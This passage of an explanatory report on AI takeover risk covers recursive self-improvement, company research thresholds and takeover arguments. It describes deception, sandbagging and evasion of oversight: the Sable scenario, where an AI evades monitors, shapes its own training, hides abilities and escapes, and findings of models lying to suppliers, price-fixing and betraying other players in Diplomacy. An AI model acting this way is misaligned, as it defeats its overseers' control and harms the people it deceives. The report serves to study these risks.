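| Fifth | 6.9 | 27.6 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 78 |

At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long and progress is exponential. The loop sustains itself when r is above 1. Progress slows down when r is below 1, but it can still be substantial. With r = 0.7, the first five doublings would take about eight years and make software about eleven times as efficient.

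With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into the same eight years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, perhaps because the algorithms were approaching the best that the hardware allows. A value above 1 today would therefore predict an acceleration, but not how long it would last.

### What is known about r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this value. They base it on a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, and on evidence that AI companies' staff and chips have been roughly tripling each year.

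Other estimates of software progress give very different values of r. One estimate, for the initial training of the largest models, is that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If research effort still triples, r would be about 0.83. Another estimate, which includes every stage of development, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their ranges extend both above and below 1, and they think the underlying data have serious problems.

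Better data of the same kind might not settle the matter, because AI companies have historically added researchers and computers together. In the example above, the amount of research grows while the hardware stays the same. If progress depends heavily on large experiments, extra researchers without extra computers will achieve less than the historical figures suggest, and the relevant value of r will be lower.

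### Time horizons

The best-known measure of whether AI systems could take over more of this research is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's January 2026 figures, this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

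A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours fails about half of the tasks that take a person that long, so the figure doesn't show that the model could replace a researcher for two working days. A researcher who failed that often, without anyone knowing which work was wrong, would need a lot of supervision. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could *reliably* complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, which is much shorter than the 50% time horizons of the best models. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding what would count as success.

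Even so, time horizons have been doubling every few months since 2024, and if this continued, models would soon complete tasks that take a person weeks. METR's current tasks are too short to show whether that is happening.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. This is the most direct published measure of automation, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the research went, because Claude might lead many projects that matter little or that people would have finished just as quickly.

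The same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set research priorities, so by OpenAI's definition it assists researchers but does not fully automate research.

OpenAI's researchers use AI much more than they used to. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise, in late July, began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth having, but a company could spend far more on agents and make only slightly faster progress.

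In a survey reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People sometimes misjudge such gains, and a 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. A system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 gives more objective evidence, and it found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. An engineer can write code four times as fast without doubling the pace of progress, because coding is only part of the work.

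### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do the rest of the work. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for experiments, and web access. The findings were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look them up. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

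The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But the authors rejected the agents' two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

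The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to what they had already written, whereas a researcher who got the same comments might have run a better experiment.

The study used only two papers, and the authors knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A different setup might have helped the agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions when run with OpenAI's own agent software. The study also didn't test models such as Claude Opus 5. It is good evidence that the tested models could not fully automate research, but weak evidence about how long that will remain true of AI systems.

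Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human results on narrow tasks, such as training a small model faster. But even on these tasks, results depend on how much improvement is left to find. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 trying to improve the March 2026 version of a training program from a public contest. Contributors had already made the program highly efficient, and the models made only small contributions (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 2026). *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low-hanging fruit, so that its first day's work is a poor guide to how much it could pick in a season.

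### Has the loop started?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In a paper the same month, more than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had earlier estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

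Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's models have not been improving on the company's real research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining loop, though they think it is getting stronger.

Their calculation replaces one assumption in the simple example above, that software twice as efficient does twice as much research. They ask how much more capable the software becomes, and how much research that extra capability is worth. For a loop, the following product must exceed 1:

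r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software efficiency)

Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

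One estimate of what a point is worth compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that the older model gave researchers no clear benefit and that the newer one gives them the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would require a roughly tenfold benefit.

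The comparison probably overstates the loop's strength. The fourfold figure is likely too high, and a gain in people's productivity usually exceeds the resulting gain in total research, since research also needs computing power. But averaging over 16 points could hide a recent increase, because the latest points may be worth much more than the first. The calculation also combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model.

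The conclusion depends even more on r. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, each point would need to add only about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold. If r were 0.83, each point would need to add about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If software progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and in the note for METR, two of them say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

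Much of the apparent disagreement with Amodei is about words. AI clearly helps with AI research, so some feedback has started. There is much weaker published evidence that this feedback would keep progress accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computers. On balance, the evidence suggests that it would not yet do so, but the conclusion would reverse if one uncertain number were off by a factor of two.

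### Computing power and experiments

A loop could also start and then stall. The most important possible bottleneck is computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. If a test of a new training method occupies a thousand chips for a week, a hundred more automated researchers will not make it finish sooner. They might choose better tests or learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how far this could replace large experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from past changes in the prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

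Computing power also affects how much better algorithms improve the finished models. Many past advances in algorithms have helped big models more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only up to a ceiling set by the computing power available for training, and automated research would soon have to wait for more chips. But researchers may have found such algorithms because their supply of chips kept growing, and might have found different ones if it had been fixed.

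Uneven progress could also end an acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI researchers can improve only one. If they make that one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. This is less than a twofold improvement, and further work on the same process could save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with the largest gains in work that is easy to check.

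However, hardware will not stay fixed. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. This economic loop is slower, but it could relieve the bottlenecks and restart the acceleration. Unlike software research, it depends on public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

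### From research skill to dangerous skills

Even a strong feedback loop might not produce the abilities that the risk arguments require. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones to keep going. AI systems could therefore become vastly better at making training cheaper and at similar tasks in coding and mathematics, without improving nearly as much at work where success is hard to measure.

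This objection is stronger against some risk arguments than others. An attack on a test system either works or fails, which makes it easy to check whether a system has found a software flaw, so an acceleration in narrow capabilities would probably include hacking. Winning over voters or running a political campaign against opponents who adapt would be harder to practise, and a system might need data from the world that computer research could not supply.

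The gap might not last, however. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores could discover how to build models that learn new tasks from very few examples or keep learning while in use. These models could then pick up many other skills quickly. The argument from AI research to superintelligence depends on something like this happening, and there is little evidence yet on whether it would.

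### Company thresholds for AI research

The leading companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to do AI research as a dangerous capability in its own right. One reason, given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), is that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems if those systems could fully build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. The table shows thresholds from the companies' 2025 frameworks, though Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

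| Company | Threshold | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
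| Anthropic | AI R&D-5 | Cause about two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's High threshold describes useful assistance. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 describes automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and Google DeepMind's automation level describes automating the work of a whole team. An entry-level researcher mostly carries out other people's plans, while a team also has to decide what is worth doing, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly. A model could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold long before Google DeepMind's.

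None of the thresholds requires a self-sustaining loop. Research could become twice or even five times as fast and then level off, with r below 1 throughout. Not requiring a loop is sensible for safety, because a temporary acceleration could still produce dangerous models before anyone was ready for them, and companies can observe the speed of progress more easily than they can estimate r.

A company that relies on measuring speed gets its evidence late. OpenAI's example of a fivefold acceleration is a new generation of models in four weeks. A company that waited to see whether this pace lasted four months would have trained about four new generations by then. OpenAI's Critical threshold avoids this delay by also counting a superhuman research scientist, but a company would then need a convincing test of scientific judgement, which is much harder to design than a test of programming.

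## Takeover by a superintelligence

The oldest takeover argument also assumes the most capable AI. It holds that a system far more intelligent than people could take control of the world even if they resisted, and would have a reason to do so unless its goals closely matched theirs. Turing and Good anticipated the argument, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed it at length. The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

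### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain. It might think much faster than a person, combine many lesser minds, or think better. To explain how it would gain power, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help. The first two columns of the table follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on these superpowers, and the third gives examples of how one superpower could lead to others.

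| Superpower | Use in a takeover | How it could lead to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | It designs whatever skills it lacks |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition | It works out which skill to acquire next, and how |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | It talks AI researchers into improving it |
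| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | It runs its own research on stolen computers |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | It sells inventions and spends the proceeds on research |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | It hires experts and buys computing power |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A system that could hack better than any person would not qualify if the world's security teams, using their own AI tools, could keep it out.

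A system might need only one superpower at first, because it could use that one to develop the rest. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route, and it relies on the recursive self-improvement discussed above. The other routes depend on people and markets, so they take time and leave evidence. They also require ordinary competence in other areas. A skilled manipulator would have to know what to ask AI researchers for, and a system that hired them would have to manage them and hide its purpose. One superpower might therefore be enough, but only for a system that was already fairly capable at most other things.

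In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at improving itself. Once it does most of the work of improving itself, it acquires the "superpowers" it lacks. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In this argument, the system has a decisive strategic advantage by the time it acts openly, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. How capable it must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A system could cause a catastrophe with a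 smaller lead, which Kaj Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage".

The closest historical example is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It isn't clear that the United States could have used it to rule the world, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory and much of its army. The United States didn't try, and instead proposed international control of nuclear technology. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the factors that restrain people from exploiting such an advantage would not restrain an AI. One such factor is that most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

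An AI without that caution might attempt a takeover with a smaller lead than a government would want, but it would still need the same ability to succeed.

Bostrom also considers a "wise singleton", a patient and internally united agent that has no opponents and is careful not to destroy itself. He thinks such an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. So the takeover argument presupposes superintelligence mainly because people would fight back.

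Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes examining concrete pathways to such an advantage one at a time, asking how plausible each is and whether it relies on something like drones or on a fundamental breakthrough such as nanotechnology. This is a good way to find a capability threshold, since drones and nanotechnology require very different amounts of new science.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares have their AI do

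Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises the plot. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the story with AI in Context's video version, quotes many of the details.

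A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has a humanlike long-term memory, thinks better the more computers it uses, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs Sable on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours, using 200,000 specialised chips. In that time Sable produces more than a trillion of these lists. Even if each list were worth only one word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much.

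Sable spends part of the night learning and improving how it thinks. Its reasoning changes so much that Galvanic's alarms, which were trained on an earlier form of dangerous thoughts, no longer detect them. Sable realises that it could get more of what it wants by escaping. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on its successful work, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving problems, and the training strengthens those thoughts in future copies. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention.

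Galvanic then releases Sable to companies. Its copies begin to coordinate, steal Sable's weights, and obtain 2,000 chips through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing time. Sable doesn't yet know how to make itself more intelligent without changing its goals. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public.

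Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams, work as remote freelancers, influence lobbyists and supply criminals with software. Sable also uses human intermediaries to gain access to robots and seek access to biological laboratories. Three months later, it treats rival AI as the main threat. It sabotages other companies' training runs and stirs up scandals, but it can't reach some military laboratories.

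Sable then has a specialised version of itself design a virus that gives people cancer. Governments turn to Sable-mini for personalised cures and devote every available chip to running it. Within six months a tenth of the world's population has died. The shortage of workers ends resistance to automation, and robots gradually replace the people who died.

Sable does not become superintelligent until three years after it leaves the laboratory, when it understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It then builds molecular machines and uses the Earth and the other solid planets as raw material, and nobody survives.

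Sable gains nearly all of its power before it becomes superintelligent. Until then it needs detailed knowledge of its own training, expert hacking and biology, and the ability to manage a secret worldwide operation for months. It also benefits from what people give it, including millions of users and, during the epidemic, all the world's AI chips. So although the book is about superintelligence, most of its story describes a takeover by a less capable AI. AI in Context's retelling makes Sable more like current models by having it reason in text and run as many separate copies, because the group thinks a dangerous scenario might not need a major breakthrough in how AI systems work.

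In *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book's story about an AI called Sable isn't a prediction. Each event may be plausible, but a long sequence of plausible events is still unlikely. (Ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, would all happen only about 11% of the time.) They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. According to the book's website, they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of Sable's expansion.

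Proponents of the takeover argument compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. A human player can predict losing to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves.

The comparison to chess depends on the starting position. Chess players begin with the same pieces, and a much stronger player can still lose after giving up enough of them. An AI would begin without an army, a legal right to own anything, or control over its own electricity. Having many paths also helps an AI less if one defence blocks most of them. For example, if governments could find every large cluster of chips and check what it was running, it wouldn't matter much whether Sable had stolen its chips or rented them. A Lawfare review calls the book's central thesis unproven, which seems right about the claim that defeat is certain. But the story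 shows that a defender would have to block many paths, most of which don't require superhuman skill.

### Whether "intelligence" has two meanings

Some philosophers think the argument fails before anyone asks about chips or viruses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
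2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the "orthogonality thesis".)
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of achieving a given goal.

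If both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense, one of them is supposed to be false. Suppose both are about general intelligence. People can think about their goals, decide that some are not worth having, and act on that decision. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that it could have just any goal.

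Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo had a great deal of this within Go, but it posed no danger because it could not consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that could widen its view enough to think of robbing a bank should also be able to notice that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they see no good reason why it would be unable to think about ethics.

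Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about ethics, since otherwise it would not be superintelligent, but he doubts that it would change its final goal as a result. Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and by that standard changing its goal would usually be a mistake. It would agree to change, however, if a more powerful AI offered to maintain an enormous heap of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise.

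Häggström also notes that by calling a thought "accessible" to an AI, Müller and Cannon might mean either that the AI can consider whether the thought is true or that it can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than an unintelligent person to conclude that it is. It could likewise consider whether killing everyone is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would conclude that the killing isn't bad in itself. It would also understand that the killing causes suffering, but it would have no reason to care.

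This reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that his defence is partly circular, because he assumes that an AI can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which the three claims would rule out. He is sceptical of the claims, but recommends giving them some probability and lowering the risk estimate accordingly. People might not be safe even if the claims are true. If morality required maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral AI might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

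The argument survives the objection, but it shows only that the danger is possible, because its second premise covers the goals an AI could have and not which ones companies are likely to give it. Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, but people have many conflicting goals and can criticise one from the standpoint of another. This doesn't show that every intelligent system must converge on ethics. The paperclip maker may still be a poor model of real AI. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that many useful systems might behave as if they were pursuing a goal in familiar situations without looking for every possible way to achieve it. A system that helped a supermarket make money might plan and forecast well but never consider seizing power. She also observes that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason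 to spend the time gathering resources.

The comparison with AlphaGo is more useful for setting a capability threshold. Both sides agree that superhuman problem-solving isn't dangerous in this way unless the system can also see how the wider world affects its goal, which is close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. The two papers hardly discuss the other half of the first premise, that a superintelligence would be out of human control, and mostly assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat people.

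### Whether intelligence brings power

Bostrom supports this assumption by arguing that humans dominate the planet with mental faculties only slightly better than those of their closest relatives, so a much greater intelligence should be far more powerful. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, that much larger increases in brain size came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between a person and a mouse, while Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

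Early humans with brains like ours had far less power over nature than we do. Much of our power came later, as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. This weakens the inference from individual intelligence to power, but it isn't very reassuring about AI. A model starts with a large part of humanity's written knowledge, and a new skill can pass from one copy to another far faster than a student can learn it from a teacher.

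Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People have always used tools to increase their power, and AI is one of those tools, so they argue that an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, not with unaided people. They also expect institutions to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, often decades after the technology becomes available. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

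Grace similarly questions how much room there is above human performance in skills such as persuasion and strategy. Even a superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always force a draw. Persuasion might also have a limit if listeners have firm interests and can walk away. Strategy is limited by chance events and by secrets that no reasoning can reveal. If the best human teams already perform close to these limits, a superintelligence would have little advantage over them.

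The strongest reply is that AI tools make people stronger only if the tools work in their interest. A government that relied on AI to detect hacking could be worse off than one without it if that AI were secretly helping the hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison therefore assumes that people can trust the systems they use, which people who argue that AIs may scheme dispute. An AI can also act before institutions adopt it. For example, nobody at Hugging Face had given OpenAI's agents a role in running its servers.

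AI systems could also make up for a low limit on skill by working at large scale. A model that was only as persuasive as a good salesperson could still hold millions of conversations at once and combine what it learned from them. A small advantage may also be enough if it recurs. Grace's own outline of the standard case includes a version in which AI systems gain control gradually, because their greater intelligence repeatedly gets them more than their share of resources. This would require a much smaller advantage than a sudden takeover, though people would have more time to notice and respond.

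One member of the reading group on Bostrom's book worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another answered that before that happened, governments would close the stock markets or make traders come in person and sign on paper. Skill at trading under one set of rules is not enough if opponents can change the rules. To keep its winnings, the AI would also need to hide its success, win over the regulators, or have some other kind of power. That requires something closer to strategic competence than to trading skill.

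### Business simulations and real shops

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that evidence has already refuted, or soon will refute, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. A fair amount of evidence now exists on these and other skills that a strategist would need, though most of it comes from small or artificial contests.

Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether models could pursue a simple aim for a long time. Each model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But every model sometimes failed badly. Some treated orders as delivered when they had not arrived, and one tried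 to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Later models did better at a harder version that covers a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of about $8,000. It also lied to suppliers and organised price-fixing when competing with other models. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so the model had much room to improve even in this small business.

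Real customers are harder to deal with. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes at a loss, and lost money overall. Newer models and better software made a second version mostly profitable by the end of the year. But reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a similar shop in their newsroom to give away nearly everything, including a games console. An agent trying to gain power by manipulating people would have to be much harder to manipulate than these shopkeepers were.

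### Diplomacy and war games

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to political strategy. Seven players negotiate in private, make alliances that nobody can enforce, and then move at the same time. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning program, played 40 online games against people who didn't know it was an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

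Cicero was built to play Diplomacy, but in 2025 the publication Every had general-purpose language models play the game against one another. OpenAI's o3 did best, largely through deceit. In one game it won Claude Opus 4 over by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then eliminated Claude. This shows that a general-purpose model can plan a betrayal, but not that it could deceive an experienced diplomat, because Claude had accepted an impossible offer.

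In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions and credibility, and sometimes signalled one thing while doing another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

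The models could clearly reason about deception and threats, but they may not have been good strategists. They used nuclear weapons in nearly every crisis, and neither a human leader who did that nor the leader's country would survive long. The models also played only one another, so their win rates don't measure how well they would do against experienced officials.

### Persuasion trials

Within strategy, the evidence of superhuman ability is strongest for persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while a partner tried by text to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about 68% of the time and the human's about 60% of the time. The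 model was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz takers, even though quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

That last result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the people who followed bad advice acted against their own interests. But they lost only a little money, they had no strong views on the questions, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals.

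In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

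These effects are substantial, and more training might have increased them. But the trial measured what people told researchers after a single conversation, in which nobody argued the other side. An AI trying to change a government's policy would face rival campaigns, journalists, and officials who could lose their jobs for taking its advice.

### Forecasting contests

A strategist also has to anticipate events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities from models and people for events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. It scores forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 0.101 for the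 best model. It extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. In summer 2025, a system from the company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with several hundred entrants.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held in late 2025, but only narrowly. An AI that equalled superforecasters would not fully refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people who work in teams and may use software. Forecasting is also only a limited part of strategy. Most events in forecasting contests don't depend on the forecast, whereas a plan to take power changes what other people do once they suspect it.

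### Why these tests don't reach world scale

Models can outperform ordinary people at some kinds of persuasion, deceive other models at Diplomacy and forecast nearly as well as experts. Different systems achieved these results, mostly under conditions that left out the difficult part of a world-scale contest, so the results do not show that models already have most of the capabilities a takeover needs.

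In every test, someone else chose the goal, the rules and the starting resources. A Diplomacy player begins with armies and a place in the negotiations, and the other six can't unite to switch it off. An AI attempting a takeover would have to acquire its resources while avoiding suspicion, and the people it threatened could pass laws, cut off its power or form new alliances. The tests are also short. The longest cover a simulated year or several months in a shop, and none has capable opponents who study the model's methods throughout and adapt to them.

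Better tests could close part of this gap. Researchers could set AI systems against teams of experienced officials for months, let both sides use AI tools, and allow the humans to change the rules. They could also hide the important contest inside a larger simulated economy, to see whether a model finds it. But takeover has no equivalent of Karnofsky's limit eval, in which novices try a harmless task about as hard as making a weapon. The task closest to taking over the world against real opposition would itself be dangerous, and a simulation populated by other models would show only how well a system predicts those models.

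Even a well-designed exercise would be difficult to interpret. A model might lose on purpose to hide its abilities. A model that tried to win and failed might have succeeded with more copies, more time or better tools, as the group behaviour of the July agents suggests. A win might depend on the organisers' assumptions about how governments behave, which nobody can check in advance. The results can rule out some claims, such as that models can't sustain a deception or outperform people at persuasion, but they can't establish how much more ability a system would need to defeat organised human resistance.

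## Takeover without superintelligence

An AI takeover may not require superintelligence. Joseph Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks. Kaj Sotala considers systems with just one or two dangerous skills, which might kill millions of people without controlling the world. Holden Karnofsky thinks AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. All three arguments require less ability from any single system, but each needs some other factor to compensate.

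### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power (advanced capability), make and carry out plans using a model of the world (agentic planning), and understand the effects of gaining or keeping power (strategic awareness).

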